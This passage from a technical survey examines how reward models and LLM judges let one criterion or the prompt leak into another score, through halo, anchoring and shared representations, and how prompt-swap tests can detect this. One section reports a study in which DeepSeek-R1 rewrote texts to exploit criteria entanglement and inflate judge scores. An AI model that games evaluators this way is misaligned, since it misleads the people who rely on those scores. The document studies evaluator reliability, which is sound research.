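| Attribute made worse | Accuracy | Compliance | Clarity | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Compliance | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
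| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Coverage | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Fidelity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

In every row, the targeted head's score fell the most, which ProbeRM's developers take as evidence that the shared vector disentangles the five criteria. But the four heads other than clarity all fell further when the edit damaged clarity than when it damaged their own attribute. The accuracy score, for example, fell 0.63 points for unclear writing and 0.15 for factual errors. Some of this may be fair, since the clarity edits were probably more drastic and a garbled answer can also fail to comply with a request. Still, it is hard to see why worse presentation should lower the accuracy score so much more than factual errors do.

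The weights show the same mixture. The five heads share a direction, and the differences between the heads became distinct only after Wang and colleagues removed it. The heads also carry separate information. Each head's score still correlated best with its own label, at 0.59 to 0.79, after what it had in common with the other four scores was removed and the same was done for the labels.

The edits left the prompt unchanged, so the table measures spillover between attributes rather than context leakage, but it gives a rough idea of what a new prompt might do. The compliance edits lowered clarity by 0.43 points for every point they lowered compliance. If an unrelated prompt cut compliance by 2 points and clarity fell in the same proportion, clarity would drop by about 0.9 with no change to the response. Some of that drop might be legitimate, because ProbeRM's rubric includes whether an answer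 is "concise relative to the request".

Attributes can also share parts deeper in the transformer. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on preferences for helpfulness, for harmlessness or for both. The models trained on both often did worse than the specialists, which were trained on only one. Of the comparisons that at least one specialist got right, the models trained on both got only 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Guessing would get half of the two-way comparisons right, so these figures understate the loss.

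Tanwar and Atanasova then listed the most active tenth of each specialist's neurons on its own kind of data. Nearly half of the neurons on the two lists were the same. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the helpful model into the mixed one shifted its behaviour in one direction, and copying from the harmless model shifted it in the opposite direction. These opposite effects are better evidence than the overlap that the two objectives compete for the same neurons, since a neuron that responds strongly to any conversation would appear on both lists. Because each model has a single score and both objectives depend on the prompt, the study examines the sharing that makes leakage possible but does not measure leakage. It also used GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are tiny by current standards, and larger models may have more capacity to represent the objectives separately.

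### Labels that are wrong for one attribute

When a developer trains the transformer along with the heads, a bad label for one attribute can also change the others. For squared error, each example pushes the shared vector along

$$-\sum_k \big(s_k - \ell_k\big)\, w_k$$

where ℓ_k is the label for attribute k. If an alignment label is far too low, training moves the vector so as to lower the alignment score. A visual-quality head with weights in a similar direction then gives a lower score too, even if the visual-quality label was correct.

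Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026), in *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, looked for such labels in a dataset of about 36,900 videos with human ratings on five attributes. Influence functions estimate how much a training example affects a model. The team computed an example's effect on its own loss separately for each attribute, using only the final layer, where the estimate reduces to

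$$S_k \approx (s_k - \ell_k)^2\, \lVert h \rVert^2$$

This is the squared error times the squared length of the vector. All five heads share the vector, so when one example has a high value for alignment and a low one for visual quality, the difference comes entirely from the errors.

The unreliable examples were largely different for each attribute. Wang and colleagues took the highest-scoring 0.5% for each of the five attributes. Together, these lists covered 2.14% of the data, close to the 2.5% they would have covered with no overlap. Among the top 1% for text alignment, 84.8% had the lowest possible label, and many of those labels were too harsh. For example, annotators gave the lowest alignment score to a video for the prompt "a knight on horse walks through the fog", but reviewers later rated it 4.

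Correcting the labels in that top 1% raised the model's rank correlation with human alignment ratings from 0.506 to 0.516 and changed the correlations for the other attributes by at most about 0.003. Removing the riskiest examples for each attribute raised the average correlation across all five attributes from 0.683 to 0.696, while removing examples by their total influence lowered it slightly, to 0.678. These gains are modest, but they support judging a label's reliability separately for each attribute.

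The method is much less suited to finding halo. It flags labels that the model fails to fit. When the researchers corrupted a random 10% of the labels for one attribute, it separated them from the rest almost perfectly. But a model learns to reproduce halo that all the annotators share, so the errors stay small and the method doesn't flag those labels. A developer could clean a dataset with this method and leave the leakage intact.

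### Entanglement before reward training

Some of the mixing may be present before a developer collects any preference labels. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models confuse different kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences describing actions from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, the same actions took place near an object, such as a watch, at four price levels. Moral value was therefore unrelated to grammar in the first set and to price in the second. People judged morality and grammaticality almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05 between their ratings.

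Many models did not keep morality and grammaticality apart. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of the two correlated at 0.48, and it gave a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop a grammaticality rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. Moral content affected the models' grammaticality ratings, but their moral ratings hardly varied with grammar. Of 30 models, 11 showed a significant correlation between morality and grammaticality, all open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. For economic value, the number was 19, including two small closed models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The large closed models kept the attributes apart.

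Cho and colleagues also found a direction in the internal vectors of each of three open-weight models that separated moral from immoral sentences. When they reversed the vectors along this direction while the model rated grammar or prices, the ratings became more accurate. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Moral information had therefore been interfering with the other judgments. The overlap between the directions appeared in both the instruction-tuned models and the base versions, which had only been pretrained, so reward training cannot have caused all of it.

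Strictly, this is a halo effect, because the moral content is in the rated sentence rather than in a prompt. It still bears on context leakage because developers build reward models on this kind of model. For example, *Pragma-VL* uses a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model from the Qwen2.5 family. If the model's representations of different senses of "good" already overlap, its vector for a poor match with the prompt may also resemble its vector for a poor picture.

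Cho and colleagues retested the affected models after adding a definition of each attribute, a few rated examples, or a request to reason step by step before rating to the instructions. These changes helped to varying degrees.

| Instructions | Models still mixing morality and grammar | Models still mixing morality and price |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 of 11 | 19 of 19 |
| With definitions | 6 of 11 | 5 of 19 |
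| With rated examples | 10 of 11 | 16 of 19 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0 of 11 | 4 of 19 |

Examples often increased the leakage, raising the correlation between morality and grammaticality in Qwen2.5 7B from 0.48 to 0.72. Reasoning worked best, but it did not help a few models on prices, and in Gemma 2 27B the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.69. Unlike an LLM judge, a linear head cannot reason before it answers, because it computes its score in one step from whatever the vector contains.

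A head can, however, remove alignment from its score by subtraction. Suppose h₁ is v + 0.3t and h₂ is t, where v is visual quality and t is alignment. Weights of 1 and −0.3 recover v exactly, and least squares finds those weights from clean labels. If the labels are v + 0.2t instead, least squares finds weights of 1 and −0.1, which leave 0.2t in the score. An entangled vector therefore needn't produce a leaking score, provided that the vector also represents alignment separately and the head can learn from the training data how much of it to subtract.

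## How one judgment colours another in LLM judges

An LLM judge has no separate heads. It writes its scores as text, one token at a time, and each new token can depend on everything before it, including the scores that the judge has just written. If it scores K criteria in one call, the probability of a full set of scores is

$$P(s_1,\dots,s_K \mid x,y,R) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s_k \mid x,\, y,\, R,\, s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})$$

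where R is the whole rubric, the written list of criteria. A visual-quality score can therefore vary with the prompt x, with the other criteria in R and with any score that comes before it. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of answers about images, treats such dependence as inevitable when a judge scores everything in a single call. The formula only permits it, though, and experiments have to establish how large it is.

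Suppose the video evaluator from the earlier examples gives a visual-quality score equal to the clip's real visual quality, plus a tenth of the clip's actual text alignment, plus a tenth of the alignment score the judge has already written. When a new prompt lowers alignment from 4 to 1, the visual-quality score falls by 0.6, of which 0.3 comes directly from the prompt and 0.3 from the written score. Asking for visual quality first removes the 0.3 from the written score, unless the judge comments on the whole clip before giving any scores. A separate call for visual quality also removes it. Only a separate call that omits the prompt removes both parts. A joint call can't omit the prompt because the judge needs it to score text alignment.

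### Anchoring in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The best-known evidence comes from Stureborg and colleagues, who used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first half of 2023. Their results are out of date for current judges, but they shaped later practice. They had GPT-4 score SummEval's news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one response. GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts' scores. GPT-4's coherence score therefore accounted for 96% of the variance in its consistency score, compared with 10% for the experts.

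Stureborg and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, after the human tendency to stay close to a number seen earlier. The gap between the two correlations probably exaggerates the effect. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, while GPT-4 often gave low scores. Scores bunched at the top of a scale, like the experts', tend to correlate weakly with anything. The experiment also compared GPT-4 with people rather than with GPT-4 scoring one attribute per call, which would have shown how much of the correlation came from putting the scores in one response.

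Changing the order of the attributes is a more direct test. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score all four attributes in one response, with coherence in first, second, third or fourth place. They measured agreement with the experts by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two raters order the summaries identically and 0 when their orders are unrelated. For coherence, τ was 0.400 in first place, 0.391 in second, 0.359 in third and 0.368 in fourth. Agreement was therefore up to about 10% lower when the judge scored coherence after other attributes. The earlier scores may have influenced the coherence score, or the judge may have done worse later in a response regardless of those scores.

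*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) uses SummEval and HANNA, a set of stories rated on six criteria. It treats the order in which a prompt lists the criteria as a separate source of bias, since a criterion's average score can change with its position in the list. A fixed order would give every output the same advantage or handicap, so the bias is easy to miss.

### Fluency with and without the article

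Stureborg and colleagues also removed the source article from GPT-3.5's input. The table shows Kendall's τ between its scores and the experts'.

| Attribute | With the article | Without the article |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.346 | 0.291 |
| Consistency | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Relevance | 0.330 | 0.183 |
| Fluency | 0.237 | 0.212 |

Surprisingly, the relevance row shows some agreement even without the article. GPT-3.5 was presumably using features of the summaries that happened to correlate with relevance. In the fluency row, the article made a difference when it should not have.

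If the drop from 0.237 to 0.212 is more than noise, the article affected how GPT-3.5 ranked summaries for fluency. The rankings agreed better with the experts when GPT-3.5 had the article, so the article did not necessarily make them worse. One possible reason is a halo effect in the experts' labels. The same experts rated all four attributes, including consistency, which required them to know the article. If they gave lower fluency scores to summaries with factual errors, a judge that can check the facts will match their labels better than one that sees only the summary.

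The experts' labels give some support for a halo effect. Haldar and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, to measure how closely the experts' ratings on different attributes agreed. Alpha was 0.43 between consistency and fluency, while neither agreed with coherence or relevance better than chance. But summarization systems that get facts wrong may also write less fluent sentences, which would produce the same pattern without a halo effect.

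Seeing the article could help the judge score the summary's sentences even if the labels were perfectly clean, as text alignment helped the visual-quality head in the previous section's worked example. The article exposes factual errors, which may suggest that a weak system wrote the summary, and weak systems write worse sentences. Using that clue improves agreement with the labels on ordinary data, but it is still leakage.

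The drop is also small. For 1,600 independent summaries, the standard error of τ would be roughly 0.017. Scoring the same summaries both times makes the comparison more precise, but drawing them from only 100 articles makes it less precise. Agreement with experts is also an insensitive measure of leakage, because individual fluency scores could move up and down by a whole point without changing τ much.

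In the same study, GPT-4's ratings also varied with the articles' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 for fluency came from articles with an average perplexity of 7.06, and those it rated 3 came from articles averaging 8.48. The experts' ratings showed no such trend. This may be offset leakage, with a predictable article raising the score of every summary of it. It may also arise because summaries borrow wording from their articles, so predictable articles tend to have predictable summaries, which GPT-4 favoured more than the experts did. These data can't separate the two effects because each summary appeared only with its own article.

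Stureborg and colleagues recommend keeping the article even for attributes that don't need it, because agreement falls without it. Haldar and colleagues withheld it when scoring fluency. Keeping the article suits a developer who wants to reproduce SummEval's labels, while withholding it suits one who wants a fluency score that doesn't depend on the article.

### Criteria that move together on Arena-Hard Auto

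Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark that ranks chatbots by having an LLM judge compare their answers to 500 difficult user questions with those of a baseline model. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) used it with a rubric covering correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge gave a verdict on each criterion and then an overall verdict, all in one response. The four judges were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, none newer than early 2025. They were instructed not to mix criteria and given the example that completeness is irrelevant to correctness.

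Most pairs of criteria nonetheless had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges failed to distinguish the criteria, but much of the correlation must reflect real differences between the models. The models in that comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a model that can hardly write a sensible answer will lose on almost every criterion. The rubric adds to the overlap by describing short answers as typically scoring higher on both correctness and conciseness. Without human verdicts on the same answers and criteria, we can't tell how much of the correlation comes from the halo effect.

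Feuer and colleagues also tested whether a judge's overall score follows from its scores on the five criteria. They predicted the overall score from a weighted sum of the criterion scores, tried adding squares and products of those scores, and kept the better fit. This left 26% of the variance in the overall score unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The unexplained share was 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning and 60% without, and 71% for DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning and about 90% without.

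They interpret these figures as departures from the rubric. But the judge was instructed to weight the criteria to suit each question, and the regression uses one set of weights for all of them. Suppose a judge decides on correctness alone for half of the questions and on style alone for the rest, and the two scores are uncorrelated. The regression then leaves 50% of the variance unexplained, even though every verdict follows the rubric. If the two scores correlate at 0.93 on individual questions, the same switching leaves only 3.5% unexplained. Reweighting can therefore account for a large unexplained share only if the judge distinguishes between the criteria.

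Missing verdicts inflate DeepSeek-R1's figures too. The software recorded a tie whenever it could not extract a verdict, which happened in 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1's comparisons, depending on the set-up.

The study's index of validity includes Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items gives the same result. It is calculated for each criterion, with the questions as items. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) objects to reading such values as a property of the judge, since they also depend on which responses it scored. The same is true of correlations between criteria, which will be higher when a judge scores a mixture of terrible and excellent models than when it scores ten models of similar quality.

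Finally, Feuer and colleagues had the judges score correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The models' scores changed dramatically, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Feuer and colleagues take this to mean that scoring everything at once did not cause the failures they found. The result should reassure anyone who only wants to rank models, because averaging over 500 questions hides errors on single answers, and the gaps between these models were large. It is less reassuring for anyone who trains a model on the scores, because training compares similar answers to one question, and a much smaller change in a score can reverse the preference.

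### Rewritten answers and earlier scores

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to exploit halo, which they call "criteria entanglement bias". This is a judge's tendency to give similar scores on different criteria even when the output is weaker on some of them. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote stories and role-play dialogues to exploit this tendency, with instructions to preserve their meaning. An attack succeeded if the judge's score rose by at least 0.5 for a story or 10 points for a dialogue. The table gives the success rates alongside the rates for unattacked samples.

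| Judge | Stories, no attack | Stories, attacked | Dialogues, no attack | Dialogues, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 29% | 15% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 22% | 4% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 38% | 15% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 34% | 13% | 21% |

The attacks worked better on stories than on dialogues, raising the rate on stories by 14 to 26 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring method, because the judges scored dialogues by deducting points on each dimension independently. The two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were more vulnerable than the others on stories. Reasoning before rating usually helped language models keep morality separate from grammar in the last section, but these results show that it doesn't reliably stop one judgment from affecting another.

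A higher score is only indirect evidence of entanglement, because the rewriting may have improved some of the texts. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the attacks, and language models tend to favour their own writing, which may help explain why its rate for stories increased the most, from 8% to 34%.

In another test from the study, which is easier to interpret, judges looked for flaws in role-play dialogues, each flaw corresponding to one detailed criterion. When a judge checked all the criteria together, the number of flaws it reported levelled off at about 15, even in dialogues with 20. Checking one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judge then reported one or two flaws in dialogues that had none. Checking dimensions separately can thus introduce new errors, perhaps because a judge looking for one kind of flaw tends to find it.

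None of these experiments controls the earlier score itself. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, August 2026) does, although with a different kind of score. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, the input also stated that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers had drawn this score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text.

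The extra lines lowered the average rating for all eight models, and for seven of them the 95% interval excluded zero. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the prior score, because calling a text a revision could lower its rating even without a number, and the full condition also added the attempt count. The image-quality experiment in *Of Chains and Gains*, described earlier, came closer to isolating it by changing only the number, and found a shift of 0.82 points.

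A closer look at a few models and tasks suggested that including a low prior score mattered much more than how low it was. If the same holds for scores within one response, alignment scores of 1 and 3 would lower the visual-quality score by similar amounts, and the linear example at the start of this section would be too simple. The study included no prior scores of 4 or more, so it can't show whether a high one raises ratings.

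In the case that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the judge to disregard the extra information reduced the effect. In a separate test, the judge sorted company data with human labels into categories. When shown a wrong earlier label, it switched to that label in 10% of the cases it had otherwise got right. These anchors came from supposed earlier evaluations, whereas a judge that scores several criteria anchors on its own score for another criterion. That score usually carries some real information, which could make its influence either more reasonable or stronger.

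### Residual halo in twelve essay judges

Sunkavalli set out to measure halo while allowing for the real overlap between criteria, and registered the analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian students' essays three times, rating each of five competencies from 0 to 200. Each judge returned all five scores in one short response with no room for reasoning. The judges were three versions of Claude Sonnet, two of Claude Opus, Claude Haiku 4.5, three Amazon Nova models, two generations of Llama, and Qwen3-32B. The newest, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, are much more recent than the judges in the earlier halo studies.

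The method begins with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing human examiners:

$$\log\frac{P_m}{P_{m-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_m$$

The left side compares the chance of score level m with that of the level just below it. Level m becomes more likely relative to the lower level as the essay's overall quality θ increases, and less likely as the judge's severity α, the difficulty of the competency δ or the difficulty of reaching that level τ increases. The term ρ allows for differences between the three repetitions. The model uses these values to predict each score, and the residual is the actual score minus the predicted score, standardized.

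Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 for grammar and 80 for argument, but the judge gives it 160 and 120, so both residuals are +40. If a judge's residuals for the two competencies tend to rise and fall together across essays, the judge's own impression of each essay is affecting both scores. Residual halo is the average correlation between residuals over the ten pairs of competencies. θ already accounts for an essay's general quality, so differences in general quality between essays should not contribute to residual halo.

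The judges' residual halo averaged 0.264. Sunkavalli had planned to compare this with the residual halo of trained human raters on two sets of English essays, which averaged 0.148. The difference of 0.116 just exceeded the registered threshold of 0.10. But human halo was at most 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The comparison also set Portuguese essays scored on five competencies against English essays scored on other traits.

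Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to judges and humans together for each set. The result reversed:

| English essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The residual halo in the human ratings was now 0.36 to 0.59, even though the ratings had not changed. This is probably because the model estimates θ from whichever raters it includes. With two raters, θ is close to their average, so it absorbs half the variance of each rater's private impressions. With 13 raters, it absorbs about a thirteenth, and the rest appears as halo.

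Shared impressions among the judges create a bigger problem. Suppose all 11 judges overrate every trait of an essay because it has an elegant opening, and the two humans don't. Because the judges outnumber the humans, θ absorbs eleven thirteenths of the error. Only two thirteenths remain in the judges' residuals, while the humans' residuals turn negative on every trait and look like halo. Language models do seem to share errors. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a multilingual benchmark, the five best judges agreed more with one another (0.46 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance) than with people (0.28). The reversal may therefore come partly from the method, so it doesn't establish that LLM judges show less halo than trained raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

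### Separate calls and newer judges

Comparing two ways of using the same judge avoids most of these difficulties. Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges score 125 of the Brazilian essays again, with a separate call for each competency. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This test was not in the registered plan and included no Sonnet or Opus models. Separate calls remove both the earlier scores and the rubric's other criteria, so the test can't show which caused the halo. The other criteria can affect scores by themselves, through the criterion interference that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* describes.

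The remaining 0.16 is unsurprising, because the same model scores the same essay in every call. If its internal vectors mix different kinds of quality, as the last section described, the same overall judgment can affect all five scores. Context can also still leak directly when separate calls include the prompt. The test measured only halo, because every essay kept its own prompt.

Reducing the halo effect also does not necessarily improve agreement with people. Mikhailov and colleagues compared joint and separate calls for 12 judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The judges chose between two responses, or declared a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The study measured agreement with human choices by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives the three verdicts equal weight. Separate calls lowered the score by an average of 0.2 points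 when the judges gave only verdicts, and by 3.0 points when they wrote a rationale before each verdict.

The human labels may explain part of this. Each annotator gave all five preferences for a pair in one sitting, so the labels could contain a halo effect that only a joint call reproduces. The rationales from separate calls were also twice as long as those from joint calls, and the annotators' own explanations supported less of their content.

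Other comparisons also vary by model. In *Multi-Crit*, scoring all criteria at once clearly hurt GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but affected other judges unevenly. Many developers now score each criterion separately as a precaution. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, from September 2026, uses one call per criterion for its main results and cites Thorndike's work on human raters and the study by Stureborg and colleagues as reasons.

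Newer models do not reliably show less halo. Sunkavalli's 12 judges include five pairs in which one model succeeds another, all scored together on the Brazilian essays:

| Older judge | Residual halo | Newer judge | Residual halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.15 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.15 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 |
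| Nova Lite | 0.25 | Nova 2 Lite | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.16 |

Halo fell sharply between the two Llama generations, nearly doubled between the Nova versions, and hardly changed in the Claude models. A developer who switches to a newer judge should measure halo again.

The closest recent counterpart to the 0.979 result comes from Haldar and colleagues, who ran Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 on the same SummEval summaries with one call per criterion. Averaged over all pairs of criteria, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5, close to the experts' 0.05 and far below the 0.45 of SummEval's crowd workers. But the judges grouped the criteria differently from the experts. Gemma 3's coherence and fluency scores had an alpha of 0.53, while the experts' agreement on that pair was slightly below chance. Its consistency and fluency scores had an alpha of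 −0.42, compared with 0.43 for the experts.

A judge could have a low average alpha and still let one impression decide the order on every criterion, because alpha falls when one criterion gets lower scores than another, even if both rank the summaries identically. Both judges gave much lower scores for fluency than for consistency, possibly because SummEval's summaries are all in lower case and the rubric penalizes capitalization errors.

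Haldar and colleagues found better evidence inside the models that the two judges separate the criteria. They identified internal features, patterns of activity that appeared more often for summaries that the experts had rated high or low on a given criterion. When they searched for one criterion's features in each half of the data, the two sets overlapped by 0.86 in Gemma 3 and 0.83 in Qwen 3.5. For two different criteria, the overlap was 0.62 in Gemma 3 and 0.40 in Qwen 3.5. The judges thus represent the criteria differently, but the representations still share a good deal, especially in Gemma 3.

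## Testing whether a score ignores its context

A prompt-swap test can detect leakage whether it comes from human labels, a shared vector or an earlier score. The developer keeps an output fixed, changes its context and scores it again. The test needs no human labels because the score for a context-independent attribute should stay the same.

### Running a prompt-swap test

The test starts with a few dozen outputs that cover the range of quality the evaluator will score in practice. Some should be nearly equal in quality, because a small leak can reverse only close comparisons.

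The next step is to choose the contexts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used a protocol that other developers could copy with few changes. They scored chatbot responses for helpfulness under their own prompts and under these substitutes:

| Substitute | How they chose it | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Three rewordings of the original prompt | Sensitivity to wording alone |
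| Related task | Three prompts on a related task that ask for something else | Partial mismatch |
| Nearest | The four most similar prompts in the dataset | Partial mismatch, with real prompts |
| Length-matched | Four random prompts within 10% of the original's length | Mismatch without a change in length |
| Random | Four other prompts | Complete mismatch |
| Generic | One fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." | The effect of removing the request |

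Helpfulness depends on the prompt, so helpfulness scores should fall when the prompt changes. The average drop for the six main reward models ranged from 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations with random prompts and from 1.1 to 2.6 with related prompts. Drops this large in a visual-quality score would indicate severe leakage, because visual quality should not depend on the prompt.

Tests with related prompts predict behavior in use better than tests with random ones. Video models seldom produce a chef when the prompt asks for a dog, but they often get part of a prompt wrong. Random prompts also create prompt-video pairs unlike anything in the training data, so some of the change in score may come from the unfamiliar input itself.

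The third step is to score every output under every context. Forty clips made from ten prompts, four clips per prompt, give 400 clip-prompt pairs, and each prompt is the right one for four clips and the wrong one for 36. Adding a paraphrase and a related version of each prompt brings the total to 1,200. The developer should record all the attribute scores, including text alignment. If alignment doesn't fall when the prompt is wrong, the evaluator may be ignoring the prompt altogether, and a stable visual-quality score is then weak evidence that it can separate the attributes.

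Finally, the developer needs to estimate the noise. An LLM judge can rate each cell several times. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the mean of ten ratings per response for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth. A reward model normally returns almost the same number each time, so repeating the call doesn't help. Its score can still vary with trivial changes in the prompt, which the developer can measure by paraphrasing the prompt. In *Poolwise*, differences between paraphrases accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance in the reward models' scores.

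Formatting can matter far more. For four of the reward models, removing the marker that ends the input reduced the score drop under random prompts by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations. Developers should therefore test with the exact input format that the evaluator will receive in use.

The test needs a varied set of outputs. Scoring a single stock output under many prompts may take less compute, but the changes in its score are evidently a poor guide to how other outputs' scores change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the reply "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." under many prompts. Across prompts, its score correlated with the average score of the real responses at anywhere from −0.30 to 0.40, depending on the reward model.

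### A worked example with two videos

Suppose an evaluator gives two videos these visual-quality scores under three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Video B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The row averages are the videos' own scores, q. Subtracting the overall average of 3.3 from the column averages gives the offsets, b, which are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. The interaction, c, is whatever remains in each cell:

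$$c_k(x,y) = s_k(x,y) - (\text{row average}) - (\text{column average}) + (\text{overall average})$$

For video A, c is +0.3, 0 and −0.3. For video B, it is −0.3, 0 and +0.3.

Each part's contribution is the sum of its squared values over the six cells. Each video's average differs from 3.3 by 0.2, so the output part is 6 × 0.04 = 0.24. The offset part is 2 × (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.12, and the interaction part is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. The total is 0.72, so the output explains a third of the variance, the offset a sixth and the interaction half. If the score ignored context, the output would explain all of the variance.

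The interaction also changes the ranking. Video A leads by 1.0 under the first prompt and by 0.4 under the second, but trails by 0.2 under the third. In a larger grid, the share of pairs that change order is a useful summary because it directly measures how often the prompt would change a decision.

Noise inflates these figures. If repeated ratings of the same cell have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each cell above holds a single rating, noise adds an average of 0.04 to the output part and 0.08 to each of the other two. Subtracting these amounts leaves 0.20 for the output, 0.04 for the offset and 0.28 for the interaction, or 38%, 8% and 54% of the total. Two thirds of the apparent offset could be noise, while most of the interaction remains. With only two videos, the offset may also just be the average of the prompt's separate effects on those videos. Establishing that a prompt raises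 scores in general requires many more videos.

Another weakness of variance shares is that they depend on which outputs the developer chose. If the developer adds a very poor third video that scores 1.0 under every prompt, the output's share rises from 33% to 96% and the interaction's falls to 4%, even though videos A and B keep the same scores and still swap places under the third prompt. The developer should therefore report the leak in points on the rating scale as well as in percentages.

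It also helps to separate the effect of a matching prompt from other interactions between prompts and clips. If clips score higher on visual quality with their own prompts than with others, prompt alignment is probably leaking into the visual quality score. If particular wrong prompts favour particular clips, the cause is something else, perhaps a style that a prompt mentions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a model with a separate term for the original prompt. For helpfulness, that term was 4 to 18 times as large as the effect of which response was being scored.

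### Why pairwise accuracy misses offset leakage

The standard check on a reward model is how often it agrees with people about which of two outputs is better. Both outputs have the same prompt, so the difference between their scores is

$$s_k(x,y_A) - s_k(x,y_B) = q_k(y_A) - q_k(y_B) + c_k(x,y_A) - c_k(x,y_B)$$

The offset b_k(x) appears in both scores and cancels, so it cannot change pairwise accuracy. It also doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of several outputs for one prompt.

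Pairwise accuracy misses a prompt effect that shifts both videos' scores equally. Without the interaction, video A in the earlier example would score 3.7, 3.4 and 3.4 under the three prompts, and video B would score 3.3, 3.0 and 3.0. Video A scores 0.4 higher under every prompt, so pairwise accuracy is perfect. But with a pass mark of 3.2, video B passes under the first prompt and fails under the other two.

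Pairwise accuracy can favor the worse model for filtering a dataset, as an experiment in *Poolwise* shows. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, a dataset with up to four rated responses per prompt. One version learned the full ratings, and the other learned only the differences between responses to the same prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the second version had slightly higher pairwise accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3%. Each version then selected the top 30% of all the responses to 1,123 new prompts. The first version's selections had higher human ratings, by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The gap is small, but the first version did better in all five training runs.

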